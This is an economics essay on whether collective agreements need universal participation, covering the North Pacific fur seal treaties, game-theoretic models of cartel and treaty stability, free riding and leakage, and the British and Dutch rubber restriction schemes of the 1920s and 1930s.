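# Whether collective agreements need universal participation to be effective

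## Members, outsiders and holdouts: the terms of the question

In a collective agreement to hold back, several parties each give up something they could profitably do, on the understanding that the others will do the same. States make such agreements about pollution and fishing, and companies make them about prices (illegally, in many countries). The companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems could make them about how fast to proceed. Important parties often stay out of such agreements.

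The hunting of fur seals in the North Pacific is an early case. In 1893 an arbitration tribunal in Paris restricted the hunting of seals at sea by British and American crews, in certain seasons and within sixty miles of the Pribilof Islands, where the Alaskan herd bred. Japan took no part in the arbitration, and the rules did not apply to its ships. Japanese crews began to hunt the same herd in 1901. In the years before 1911, between 30 and 50 of their vessels worked the Bering Sea annually, free of the limits on their Canadian competitors. *The North Pacific Sealing Convention*, a 1911 editorial in the American Journal of International Law, concluded that an agreement with Britain alone would have no value without a similar one with Japan.

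Must an agreement, then, bring in everyone whose conduct bears on its goal, or can it do its work with some of them outside?

### Joining and complying

Participation means joining an agreement, and compliance means keeping its terms after joining. An outsider is any non-member that could affect the agreement's goal. A holdout is an outsider that refuses an invitation to join, or delays joining to get better terms.

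Member, outsider and holdout are roles, and one state can play several of them. The United States asked Japan and Russia to adopt the 1893 rules, and both readily agreed, provided that British and American crews accepted similar limits around the Japanese and Russian herds. Britain, a member of the 1893 arrangement, refused for the sake of the Canadian sealers, and its refusal kept Japan out. In 1897 the United States, Japan and Russia signed a one-year ban on killing seals on the high seas. Under Article 2, the ban would take effect only if Britain joined, according to the University of Oregon's catalogue entry on the treaty, *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*. This time Britain was the holdout, and the ban lapsed without coming into force.

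Failing to join an agreement and failing to comply with it harm seals in the same way, but they differ in law. A Canadian captain who hunted inside the sixty-mile zone broke a rule that bound his government, while a Japanese captain hunting beside him did not, because Japan had made no such promise. The usual remedies for cheating, such as a formal complaint or loss of reputation, therefore did not apply to the Japanese captain. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), adds that even a member can become an outsider by giving notice and withdrawing. He argues that if an agreement cannot discourage states from staying out, the question of compliance hardly arises.

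Barrett also argues the converse, that solving the problem of participation solves the problem of compliance. The worst a member is likely to do is behave as though it had never joined. A penalty that is large enough to deter it from staying out, and that the other members would really impose, will therefore also deter it from cheating, and lesser offences need only smaller penalties. This is persuasive, but it assumes that members can see each other cheat. Staying out of a treaty is public, whereas a member may exceed its quota in secret, so an agreement that everybody has signed may still need inspectors.

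States' good record of complying with treaties also does little to settle whether treaties change what states do. Barrett mentions two possible explanations for the record. States may keep their word because breaking a promise makes later agreements harder to get, or they may agree only to what they would have done anyway.

### Why anyone stays out of a good bargain

A party can do better by staying out of an agreement even when everyone would gain if everyone joined. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Each suspect does better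 by confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

The same structure appears wherever people pay for a public good, a good that nobody can be shut out of and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of two neighbours, Bob and Sally, and a radio station that costs 150 to set up and is worth 100 to each of them. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50, while Sally listens for free and gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whether or not the other pays, so neither pays and the station never goes on air.

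Sally's best outcome is free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint or spending while contributing neither. Usage varies, and Finus (2004), in a glossary for the study of environmental treaties, applies the term to members who break their obligations as well as to states that never join. Barrett points out that free riding can persist even in a treaty that every interested state has joined, if the members could agree only on terms so mild that each contributes too little.

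Most of the agreements discussed here require restraint rather than money. Economists call a herd of seals a common-pool resource rather than a public good, because a skin that one crew takes is lost to the others. But the reward for restraint, more seals next year, is open to any ship that comes, so the temptation is the same as Sally's. Cooperation is also harder in large groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* cites David Hume's example of a meadow that needs draining. Two neighbours can manage it because each sees that the project will collapse if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

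People get out of such traps by signing contracts that courts will enforce, but states have no such court. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, notes in a chapter on environmental treaties that a state may take an offender to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender appear or accept a punishment. Price cartels often can't rely on courts either, because many countries prohibit them. Treaties and cartels therefore have to depend on their members' own interest in keeping them.

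### Three kinds of damage

An outsider may do no more than fail to contribute. The FAO's chapter has a numerical example that isolates this. Ten identical countries share an environment, and each chooses how many units of pollution to clean up. Every unit, whoever cleans it, is worth 10 to every country, while the cost to the country doing the work rises with the square of its effort:

net benefit to one country = 10 × (total clean-up) − 0.125 × (own clean-up)²

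A country that considers only its own benefit cleans 40 units, the point at which one more unit would cost it the 10 that it gains. If all ten countries do this, each has a net benefit of 3,800. If three of them form a pact and count the benefit to all three, each member cleans 120 units and its net benefit rises to 4,600. The seven outsiders still clean 40 units each, and their net benefit rises to 6,200. The members may resent this, but they are better off than before the pact, and the outsiders have taken nothing from them.

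An agreement achieves even less when outsiders respond to members' restraint by doing more of the restricted activity. The offset rate, which economists call leakage, is the share of members' restraint that outsiders undo in this way. It is negative if outsiders cut back too. Barrett describes two ways in which leakage arises. First, when each extra unit of pollution does more harm than the last, clean-up by some countries makes clean-up less urgent for others, who then do less. Second, when goods are traded across borders, production that members give up can move to countries outside the agreement.

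The FAO's example includes neither mechanism, but an offset can be added to it. The three members together clean up 240 units more than they would have without a pact. If the seven outsiders respond by cleaning up 120 fewer units between them, an offset rate of 50 per cent, each member's net benefit falls to 3,400, below the 3,800 it had with no agreement. The members break even at an offset rate of one third. Above that rate they would do better to dissolve the pact, whereas outsiders that merely fail to contribute never leave them worse off than they would be without one.

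The Japanese sealing fleet was probably partly an offset, but it is hard to say how much of one. The offset rate includes only the seals that Japanese crews took because the Canadians were holding back, and some of the Japanese ships would have come anyway. The 1911 editorial also counts vessels rather than skins.

A holdout can also do harm without hunting seals, by demanding a high price for its consent. When British and American negotiators discussed a ban in 1898, the reported price of British agreement was a considerable interest in the American herd and at least half a million dollars. The United States objected to paying anyone to give up a business it considered unprofitable and, in the long run, self-destructive. Once Japan had its own sealing fleet, Washington also had to expect that Japan would feel entitled to whatever Britain received. The convention that the four powers signed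 in 1911 gave Britain and Japan 15 per cent each of the skins taken from the American and Russian herds, and the United States advanced each of them $200,000 against its share of the American skins.

Such payments move money from one party to another and need not reduce the total gain, but delay does reduce it. Eighteen years passed between the Paris award and the 1911 convention, and hunting at sea went on throughout. Hunting at sea was an especially wasteful way to take seals. *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, a history by the American ocean agency NOAA, explains that a crew that shot a female in effect killed three animals, because her unborn young and the pup waiting on shore died as well.

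### What "effective" means

An agreement is effective, in the sense that matters here, to the extent that it secures the gain that full cooperation would bring. As a fraction:

effectiveness = (result with the agreement − result with no agreement) ÷ (result with full cooperation − result with no agreement)

In the FAO's example, the ten countries have a combined net benefit of 38,000 with no agreement and 200,000 if all of them cooperate. The pact of three raises the total to 57,200, which is 19,200 of a possible gain of 162,000, or about 12 per cent. Five members would secure 35 per cent of that gain and nine would secure 89 per cent. On this arithmetic, one absentee in ten is tolerable, but whether nine countries would stay in is a separate problem, which economists study in work on stable coalitions.

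Helm and Sprinz (1999) applied a measure of this kind to two European treaties on air pollution. For sulphur dioxide, they estimated that emissions would have fallen by 41 per cent between 1980 and 1993 with no treaty and by 62 per cent under ideal cooperation. The actual fall was 49 per cent, and they put the score at 0.39. For nitrogen oxides, the score was 0.31. They sensibly included countries that had not signed, because those countries' emissions also affect the air over Europe.

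Several European members of the wider air pollution regime stayed out of the sulphur treaty. Support for the nitrogen treaty was close to universal, but it scored no better. It also required less, since its signatories only had to keep their 1994 emissions at or below the 1987 level. The comparison is tentative because the estimates of what would have happened without a treaty came from interviews with policy experts, and for nitrogen oxides from a single expert. Still, it illustrates why Helm and Sprinz refused to judge a treaty by whether its members met its targets, since modest targets are easy to meet.

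Their score measures cuts in emissions rather than the net benefit of those cuts. The FAO's pact of three achieves about 12 per cent of the net benefit that full cooperation would, but only about 7 per cent of the cuts, because the first cuts are the cheapest and bring the most net benefit.

An agreement can stay in force long after it has stopped being effective. The 1893 rules still bound Canadian crews in the years when Japanese ships hunted freely beside them. The 1911 convention lasted thirty years, until the Second World War, and the herd recovered after Congress added a five-year halt to all sealing. In theory, wider membership does not necessarily make an agreement both more effective and longer-lived. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* describes a trade-off between agreements that are narrow but deep and long-lived and agreements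 that are broad but shallow and short-lived.

The gain in the fraction is the gain the parties seek, so an effective agreement does not necessarily benefit the public. A price cartel that enrolled every producer and held its price would score close to 1, at the expense of everyone who buys the product. A rival that stayed outside and undercut the cartel would help those buyers. When an outsider "harms" an agreement, it harms the agreement's goal, which may or may not deserve protection.

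### Four answers

Most of the disagreement about universal participation concerns how outsiders behave and what it takes to bring them in. The most pessimistic view is that outsiders defeat an agreement, because the more its members hold back, the more a party gains by staying out or leaving. Others think a large enough group is sufficient, since the parties responsible for most of the activity can secure most of the gain and tolerate the rest. A third view is that full membership is attainable through pressure, payment or minimum-participation clauses, under which nobody is bound until enough others have joined. A fourth view, opposed to the other three, is that insisting on everyone is itself harmful, because it gives every holdout a veto and weakens the terms to whatever the most reluctant party will accept.

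## The case that outsiders defeat an agreement

Economists who expect outsiders to defeat an agreement usually begin by testing whether its membership would hold together. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) sets out the test for price cartels. A cartel is stable if no member would earn more by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would earn more by joining (external stability). A member leaves only if it would earn more as an outsider than it does now, after accounting for the change in price when the cartel shrinks by one firm.

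In their model, firms with identical costs sell the same product. The cartel sets the price, and each outsider sells at that price until one more unit would cost more to make than it brings in. Members have to sell less than outsiders to keep the price from falling. Outsiders therefore always earn more than members. An outsider could earn a member's profit by matching a member's output, but it produces more because that is more profitable. In 1950, the economist George Stigler noticed the same difficulty with mergers, writing that the promoter of a merger can expect from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

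d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that with a finite number of identical firms, some cartel is always stable. Their proof starts with a single firm and adds an outsider whenever one would gain by joining. Each enlarged cartel is internally stable, because the newcomer would lose by leaving and the other members are in the same position. Since the number of firms is finite, the process must end, either because no outsider wants to join or because none is left, and the resulting cartel is stable.

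The stable cartel may be very small, however. In the worked example, it has exactly three members in any industry of four or more firms. If there are ten firms, a cartel of three raises the price only about 2 per cent above the competitive level, whereas a cartel of all ten would raise it by a third. A firm has reason to stay only if its departure would noticeably change the price. When there are so many firms that no single departure affects the price, no cartel is stable.

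### Five players who hold back

The same test applies to agreements about restraint. A smaller version of the FAO's pollution example has five players, who each choose how much to hold back. Each unit of restraint adds 1 to every player's payoff, and providing q units reduces the provider's own payoff by q²/2. A player acting alone provides 1 unit. If k players form an agreement to maximize their joint payoff, each member provides k units.

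| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4.5 | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 18% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 45% |
| 4 | 9 | 16.5 | 75% |
| 5 | 12.5 | – | 100% |

Each of the five would get 12.5 in a full agreement, against 4.5 without one. But a member that leaves the full agreement gets 16.5 as the only outsider. One of the remaining four can then raise its payoff from 9 to 10.5 by leaving too. Once three members remain, none gains by leaving, because it would get 6.5 either way. (An agreement of two is also stable, because the same tie means a third would gain nothing by joining.) The agreement of three secures 45 per cent of the gain from full cooperation.

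The group stops at three because a member of any larger group saves more by leaving than it loses. A member that leaves a group of five cuts its restraint from 5 units to 1, saving 12 in costs. The other four then have one fewer partner to consider, so they each cut theirs from 5 units to 4. Total restraint falls by 8, so the leaver loses 8 in benefits. In a group of four, a leaver saves 7.5 and loses 6, and in a group of three it saves 4 and loses 4. In general, a member that leaves a group of k saves (k² − 1)/2 and loses 2(k − 1), so the saving exceeds the loss whenever k is more than 3.

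That comparison does not include the total number of players, so the limit is three whether five parties are involved or two hundred. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, gives at most three participants as the standard result for payoffs of this general kind. As the number of players grows, three members secure a smaller share of the possible gain. They secure all of it when there are three players, 67 per cent when there are four, and about 12 per cent when there are ten, as in the FAO's example. Among a hundred players, they would secure about a tenth of one per cent.

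Small groups therefore have an advantage even when their members are as selfish as anyone else. This is the strongest form of the pessimistic view, because nobody in the game cheats, misjudges the others or bears them ill will. Outsiders don't even undo the members' restraint, since each outsider provides its 1 unit whatever the members do.

The result depends heavily on two of the game's rules, though. Members always choose the terms that are best for those inside, even though milder terms might attract more members. Those who join are also bound at once, however few they are. A clause that bound nobody until all five had joined would change the result.

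### When outsiders respond

In many markets, when some firms produce less and the price rises, outsiders respond by producing more. In *Losses from Merger* (1980), a working paper later published as *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (1983), Salant, Switzer and Reynolds asked how this affects a group of firms that act as one. They studied mergers, but the arithmetic is the same for a cartel that limits its output. Every seller chooses the most profitable output given what the others are producing.

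In a numerical version, five firms have the same constant cost per unit, and the price exceeds that cost by 60 minus their total output. When the firms act separately, each produces 10 units. Total output is then 50, so the price exceeds cost by 10 and each firm earns 100.

Suppose three of the firms form a cartel. There are now three independent sellers (the cartel and two outsiders), and each produces 15 units. The margin rises to 15, and the cartel earns 225. Each member's share is 75, down from the 100 it earned before, while each outsider earns 225. The members have cut their output from 30 units to 15, and the outsiders have raised theirs from 20 to 30, so the offset rate is 67 per cent.

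With four members the offset rate falls to 50 per cent. The cartel and the one remaining outsider produce 20 units each, and each member earns 100, so the members break even while the outsider earns 400. Only a cartel of all five gains. It produces 30 units in total, and each member earns 180. For any number of firms n, a cartel of k members raises its members' profits only if

(n + 1)² > k(n − k + 2)²

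With five firms the left side is 36. The right side is 48 for three members, 36 for four and 20 for five.

Salant and colleagues showed that a partial cartel in an industry of five firms needs 80 per cent of them just to break even, and that it needs a larger share in an industry of any other size. In a large enough industry, even 98 per cent of the firms can lose by combining.

Even a profitable cartel of this kind would not last. A firm that left the full cartel would earn 400 instead of 180. Leaving would raise a firm's profit from 100 to 225 in a cartel of four, from 75 to 144 in a cartel of three, and from 72 to 100 in a cartel of two. No cartel of any size is stable in this industry, so firms would keep leaving until the cartel dissolved.

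These results support the pessimistic view, but they depend on the questionable assumption that the cartel chooses its output as though the outsiders' output were fixed, even though its members could easily foresee the outsiders' response. Salant and colleagues acknowledged the objection that firms sophisticated enough to merge would not be so naive. They also assumed that outsiders can expand at constant cost. If each extra unit costs an outsider more than the last, its response may be weaker, which would make it less risky for the members to restrict output.

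### Members who move first

A cartel that foresees how outsiders will respond can commit to its output before they choose theirs. Shaffer's *Stable cartels with a Cournot fringe* found that the stable cartel in this case contains just over half the firms. With five firms, it has four members.

In the numerical example, the four members together produce 30 units and the outsider produces 15. Each member earns 112.5 and the outsider earns 225. Members stay because leaving would cut their profit to 100, and the outsider stays out because joining would cut its profit to 180. The cartel secures about 44 per cent of the extra profit that all five could make together, whereas no cartel would hold if it did not move first.

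However, moving first doesn't always lead to restraint. Shaffer found that a cartel that moves first produces the same total however many members it has, 30 units in the example. Two firms that used to produce 20 between them would therefore expand, and the three outsiders would cut back in response. Each member earns 112.5 in a cartel of two, 100 in one of three, 112.5 in one of four and 180 in one of five. The stable size, four, is therefore close to the worst for members.

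A long debate about environmental treaties has centred on the same point. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce. He used one model in which the treaty's membership, its terms and the outsiders' actions are determined jointly, and another in which countries face the same choice repeatedly. In both, he concluded that when many countries share the resource, such treaties can achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating.

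When Barrett let signatories move first, his simulations produced stable treaties with anything from two members to every country, depending on the costs and benefits, and he did not claim that treaties must have few members. But Rubio and Ulph (2006) noted in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited* that he had not required emissions to stay at zero or above, so some countries in such simulations may have negative emissions.

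*Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, 2006) solved the model with algebra instead of simulation. It found that when there are more than four countries, exactly one size of treaty is stable, with two, three or four signatories. It also found that signatories' welfare at that size is close to the lowest it reaches at any size, as in the output example.

The limit of four holds as long as countries are still emitting, but larger treaties can become stable once emissions reach zero. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, examined when this might help, using a model in which each country chooses separately how much to emit and how much to clean up. Large coalitions form when cleanup is cheap, because outsiders then react strongly to what the coalition does, and moving first becomes more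 valuable. But in that case countries would do most of the cleanup without a treaty. When cleanup is expensive and the damage is high, a large coalition would hold only if its members' net emissions were negative, which the three economists rule out.

The correction therefore changed the predicted size of treaties much more than their predicted benefit, because Barrett's large treaties had added little to begin with. The choice between the two versions does not matter for the five-player restraint game, because outsiders there provide 1 unit whatever the members do, so members gain nothing by moving first.

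### Players of unequal size

All these models assume identical players, but real parties differ. A large player with a lot at stake might help sustain an agreement, but inequality between the parties can also cause it to fail.

Suppose one of the five players in the restraint game gains 3 from each unit of restraint and the other four gain 0.5 each. A unit is still worth 5 to the group. When all five act alone, the large player provides 3 units and each small player provides 0.5, and each small player's payoff is about 2.4. If a small player joins the large one and both consider their joint benefit, each must provide 3.5 units, and the small player's payoff falls to about −1.9. It would do better to leave, as would a small player in any agreement that includes the large one.

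The small players could make an agreement among themselves, but the large player would gain by joining it, and the terms would then become too demanding for the rest. In this version, no agreement of two or more members is stable, whereas three members could form a stable agreement if the players were equal.

Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar conclusion for countries that differ in how badly pollution harms them. These differences did not produce larger stable coalitions. With two types of country, a stable coalition was very small if it existed at all, and when the types differed strongly it included only one of them. Differences could also break up an agreement that was stable among countries harmed equally. The obvious remedy is for the large player in the example to pay the small ones for their extra effort, but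 neither the example nor the stability test allows for such payments.

### Punishing those who leave

Parties to an agreement usually deal with each other for years, and members can threaten to abandon restraint if anyone else does. In the five-player restraint game, suppose all five agree to provide 5 units every year until somebody fails to, and 1 unit each from then on. A player that breaks the agreement gets 20.5 that year and 4.5 in every later year, instead of 12.5 every year. If it cares about next year more than half as much as about this year, it will keep the agreement. If players are patient enough, a threat like this can sustain full cooperation in a group of any size.

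Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argues that such a threat is not credible. Once a country breaks the agreement, the others are supposed to punish it year after year, which also hurts them, when all of them could go back to 12.5 by starting again. Diplomats who can talk to each other will therefore renegotiate, and a country that expects this has little reason to comply. Barrett counts a threat as credible only if the countries that must carry it out would not all prefer to drop it.

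He uses a simpler game in which each country either cooperates or doesn't. In one of his examples, a country that cooperates loses 4 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. With five countries, each receives 11 when all cooperate. The best available punishment makes an offender cooperate for a while when nobody else does. During that time the other four receive only 3 each, so they would rather forgive the offender and return to 11. With two countries, each receives 2 when both cooperate, and a country that carries out the punishment receives 3. It therefore has no reason to forgive early, and the offender knows this. With these payoffs, two countries can sustain full cooperation but three cannot.

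A self-enforcing treaty can sometimes hold more than two countries together. If cooperating costs a country 149 and gives every country 1, then 150 countries can sustain full cooperation. Each gains only 1 from it, so if one defects, the others' gain falls to zero and they lose nothing by stopping too. If the cost falls to 49, full cooperation would be worth 101 to each of the 150, but a treaty can hold together only 50 of them. Each signatory would still gain only 1, while each of the 100 outsiders would gain 50. Barrett concludes that self-enforcing treaties achieve full cooperation among many countries only when there is little to gain from it.

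This conclusion is more general than the limit of three, and more disturbing. The larger the gain from cooperation, the more the remaining members lose by abandoning it over a single absentee, and the less credible their threat to do so. The conclusion depends on the parties being able to meet and forgive. Barrett says this assumption is less persuasive for companies whose cooperation is illegal, since they may be unable to negotiate openly. A secret cartel may therefore make more convincing threats than a conference of governments.

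He then removed cheating from the model. Countries choose whether to sign, signatories always keep their promises, and outsiders do as they please. With five countries and the payoffs from the first example, only two sign, the same limit as before, so perfect compliance does not increase participation. He therefore regards deterring free riders, rather than enforcing compliance, as the binding constraint on cooperation. If the countries announce their choices one after another, the first three stay out because they know that the last two will then gain by joining. Countries can thus benefit from refusing early, which helps to explain why parties delay.

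His conclusion applies to treaties whose only sanction is to withdraw the cooperation itself. He says the Montreal Protocol, the nearly universal treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a stronger sanction because it restricts trade with countries outside it.

Harstad thinks compliance can be the harder problem, partly because a member can cheat before the others notice. A country also decides whether to join only once, at the start, but it decides whether to comply every day.

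He also describes how the length of an agreement can encourage participation. When an agreement is about to expire, a country that has invested in clean technology is in a weak bargaining position, because others know it can cut emissions cheaply and will press it to accept a tight limit. Countries foresee this and invest too little, which leaves everybody worse off. A long agreement avoids the problem. But if only a few countries join, the members may prefer a short agreement in the hope of attracting more next time. A country that stays out then faces several years of low investment by everyone, so staying out becomes less attractive and the coalition can grow beyond three members. Members would want to carry out this threat of a short agreement, unlike a threat to abandon all cooperation. The threat works only where long-lived investments matter and members can change the length of the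 agreement.

### Players who look further ahead

The stability test assumes that a leaver looks only one step ahead. In *Stable cartels revisited* (2005), Diamantoudi found this odd, because the firm foresees that the price will change when it leaves but doesn't consider that other firms may leave as well. She instead let each firm judge a move by where the whole series of departures or arrivals would end.

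This reasoning overturns the main result in the five-player restraint game. The first player to leave a full agreement would get 16.5 if the other four stayed together, but one of them can gain by leaving too. The first leaver would therefore end up as one of two outsiders facing a group of three, with a payoff of 10.5. That is less than the 12.5 it gets under the full agreement, so it stays, and so does everyone else.

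With ten players, an agreement of eight can hold by the same reasoning. Each member receives a payoff of 34. If one left, others would follow until only five members remained, and the first to leave would then receive 29.5. The agreement of eight achieves 76 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 12 per cent for a group of three. It doesn't extend to all ten because two players can stay out without causing it to collapse.

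Nakanishi and Kamijo (2008), in *Constructive Proof of Existence and Characterization of the Farsighted Stable Set*, analyzed a price cartel in an industry of 20 firms. Under the one-step test, only a cartel of three is stable. When firms look ahead, cartels of 3, 5, 7, 10, 14 and 18 are all stable. *International Environmental Agreements*, a working paper by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, finds that farsighted countries can likewise sustain much larger treaties than some earlier models allowed, though not every agreement they can sustain is efficient.

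Foresight is the most serious challenge to the view that outsiders defeat an agreement, because it requires no sanctions, payments or unselfishness. But it makes large agreements possible without making them likely. In the five-player game, a group of three is as stable as a group of five, and it cannot easily grow. The fourth player would have to give up a payoff of 10.5 for one of 9 in the hope that the fifth would follow, and the fifth would prefer to stay out and collect 16.5. Farsighted players can therefore keep a full agreement more easily than they can build one member by member.

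The threat of collapse also has to be believable. Further departures are believable because each one benefits the player that leaves. But once the group has shrunk to three, all five players would gain by reassembling, with members going from 6.5 to 12.5 and outsiders from 10.5 to 12.5. If they could reassemble quickly, the first player to leave would get 16.5 until the group shrank to three, 10.5 for a short time, and then 12.5 again, so the threat keeps the group together only if a collapse would last.

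## Commodity cartels with and without the main rival producers

Rubber and oil producers each restricted supply without a major rival, then later made a new agreement that included it. Britain restricted rubber exports from Malaya and Ceylon between 1922 and 1928 without the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia), and the Dutch joined a second agreement in 1934. OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, cut oil output in the early 1980s while other producers expanded theirs, and in 2016 it reached an agreement with Russia and several others. If agreements fail because of outsiders, the second attempt should have done much better than the first in each case.

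### Rubber without the Dutch

By 1921 rubber was selling for less than it cost to grow, and the British Colonial Office appointed a committee under James Stevenson to look for a remedy. According to Wueschner, in *Herbert Hoover, Great Britain, and the Rubber Crisis, 1923-1926*, the committee at first opposed any restriction because Dutch producers would not support it. A year later it recommended restriction anyway.

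*A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*, from the years just after the scheme, describes how officials assessed each estate's "standard production", the amount of rubber it could produce. An estate could export 60 per cent of that amount at a low duty but faced a prohibitive duty if it exported more. The allowance rose by 5 or 10 percentage points when the London price in the previous quarter averaged 15 pence a pound or more, and it could fall when the price was lower. The Dutch refused to take part, but British-owned estates in their colony, which grew 25 to 30 per cent of its rubber, agreed to follow the scheme if it was compulsory in Malaya and Ceylon.

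The prices below come from Wueschner and the allowances from the trade survey.

| Year | Average New York price (cents a pound) | Allowance (share of standard production) |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 17.3 | 60% from November |
| 1923 | 29.6 | 60–65% |
| 1924 | 26.1 | 60%, falling to 50% |
| 1925 | 72.5 | rising from 50% |
| 1926 | 49.4 | 100% from February |
| 1927 | 37.8 | 60% from May |
| 1928 | 22.3 | 60% until the scheme ended in November |

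The price stayed above its 1922 level throughout, but growers were selling less. An estate that sold 60 per cent of its standard production at the average price of 1923 took in about 3 per cent more than it would have by selling all of it at the 1922 price. At the 1928 price it took in 23 per cent less.

Rubber exports under the British restriction scheme fell from 215,000 tons in 1922 to 180,000 in 1924, while those from the Dutch East Indies rose from 95,000 to 152,000, according to *Rubber exports* in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. The British share of the combined total fell from 69 to 54 per cent. In 1927 the colonial secretary, Leo Amery, conceded in Hansard's *Rubber output restriction* that the higher price must benefit unrestricted growers, though he did not expect this to harm British interests in the long run.

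Dutch exports thus grew by 57,000 tons while British exports fell by 35,000. The offset rate implied by these figures, 163 per cent, is probably much too high, because the members' restraint should be measured against what they would have exported without the scheme, and that gap was probably much wider than 35,000 tons. If the 180,000 tons of 1924 were 60 per cent of what the estates could have produced, they held back as much as 120,000 tons, and the offset rate would be at most 48 per cent.

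Some of the Dutch growth would also have come without the scheme. Frank and Musacchio note in *The International Natural Rubber Market, 1870-1930* that a rubber tree needs six to eight years to yield well. The trees that Dutch and native growers were tapping in 1924 had therefore been planted before restriction began. A higher price could persuade their owners to tap them harder, but any new trees it encouraged them to plant would not mature until about 1930, after the scheme had ended.

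Frank and Musacchio say the scheme succeeded only briefly because competition from the Dutch plantations and others drove prices down by 1926. The trade survey gives more weight to buyers. In 1925 manufacturers rushed to make a new low-pressure tyre that needed about two pounds more rubber than the old kind. The allowance had just fallen to 50 per cent, and the London price rose from 18 pence in January to 56 pence in June. The following year, manufacturers redesigned the tyre to use less rubber and made cheap tyres with reclaimed rubber. American consumption fell by about 25,000 tons, although the trade had expected it to rise by the same amount. This 50,000-ton error is nearly as large as the increase in Dutch exports between 1922 and 1924.

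These two explanations are hard to separate because the high price that encouraged Dutch growers also encouraged Americans to economize on rubber. It also prompted a search for new suppliers. Herbert Hoover, then the American secretary of commerce, asked Congress for $500,000 to investigate growing rubber in places under American control. Britain ended the controls on 1 November 1928, and the London price fell to 8.52 pence that month.

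### Why a cartel can pay with rivals outside

In the output model of the previous section, a cartel needs at least 80 per cent of an industry's firms to break even. Britain had a smaller share of the rubber trade, yet its growers did very well in 1925 and 1926. In the model, outsiders can expand indefinitely at constant cost, but growers with a fixed number of trees cannot.

In *Endogenous Cartel Formation with Heterogeneous Firms*, Bos and Harrington (2010) studied cartels whose members and rivals have limited capacity. They found that the largest firms can form a stable cartel if firms are patient enough, and that a sufficiently small firm never belongs to one. Outsiders charge slightly less than the cartel and sell everything they can make. The members share the remaining demand and leave part of their capacity idle.

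A numerical example shows why a small firm stays out of a cartel. Two large firms can each make 95 units, and a small firm can make 10. Buyers take 100 units if the price equals cost, and one unit fewer for each 1 the price rises above it. Without a cartel, competition pushes the price down to cost and no firm makes a profit.

If the two large firms form a cartel, the small firm sells its 10 units just below their price, and the cartel's most profitable margin is 45. The cartel sells 45 units at that margin, so each member earns 1,012.5, while the small firm earns about 450. If the small firm joins and all three divide sales in proportion to capacity, the margin rises only to 50, and the small firm's sales fall from 10 units to 2.5, so its profit drops to 125. The two large firms would like it to join, since each would then earn 1,187.5, but they earn 85 per cent of that without it.

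A large firm does not have this freedom. If one left, the firms outside the cartel could make 105 units, which is more than buyers would take even at cost, so the price would fall back to cost.

The calculation also shows how much outsiders reduce a cartel's profit. If they can supply a fraction *s* of what buyers would buy at a price equal to cost, the cartel earns (1 − *s*)² of the profit it would earn with no outsiders. A cartel can therefore ignore a few small rivals, since it keeps 81 per cent of that profit when *s* is one tenth, but it keeps only 25 per cent when *s* is one half.

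Capacity is fixed in this model, and over a few years that is a fair description of rubber trees or oil wells. Over a decade it isn't, because the cartel's own price gives outsiders a reason to plant or drill. The members may do well at first and leave themselves with larger rivals later. (The American tobacco settlement of 1998 dealt with small rivals through state laws that made them pay into escrow on each cigarette they sold.)

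### The Dutch come in

British and Dutch rubber planters agreed to tap no trees in May 1930, and native growers, who usually ignored such schemes, joined in. Time magazine reported that the London price began to fall sharply halfway through the month anyway. The main rival producers had taken part, but the Depression was cutting demand, and a one-month pause does little when buyers hold stocks. Later the Dutch East Indies again refused to restrict output, and the price fell to 8 cents a pound, then to about 3 cents by 1932.

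The Dutch then changed their minds, for reasons that must partly be inferred. Once Britain had abandoned the Stevenson scheme, they could no longer free ride on British restrictions. They had to choose between a joint restriction and none, and at 3 cents a pound their own estates were losing money too.

Native growers also mattered, because they could produce rubber far more cheaply than European estates. *The Most Modern Way*, a study of Malayan rubber in the Depression, describes planters wondering whether the whole industry would pass into native hands. Restricting only the estates would have hastened this, so one list of conditions for a successful cartel, reproduced in *International Rubber Regulation Agreement*, required a scheme that was workable for native growers and no harder on them than on the estates. In May 1934, a member of the British Parliament asked what guarantee there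 was that the Dutch would control native output. According to Hansard, the colonial secretary replied that the Dutch government had undertaken to do so. The Dutch government at first kept this promise with a special export tax on native rubber.

Britain, India, France, the Netherlands and Siam signed the rubber agreement on 7 May 1934. It set export quotas for each territory until the end of 1938. The Hawera Star's *Rubber Trade Control* (1934) reported that it also banned new planting and limited replanting to one fifth. The agreement therefore restricted future capacity, which the Stevenson scheme had left to producers outside it. According to Time, the committee that ran the agreement represented 98 per cent of the world's producers.

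In spring 1937 rubber sold for more than 25 cents a pound for the first time since 1929. The committee raised the quota to 90 per cent of the base. Soon afterwards consumption fell by about a quarter, and the price fell to 14 cents.

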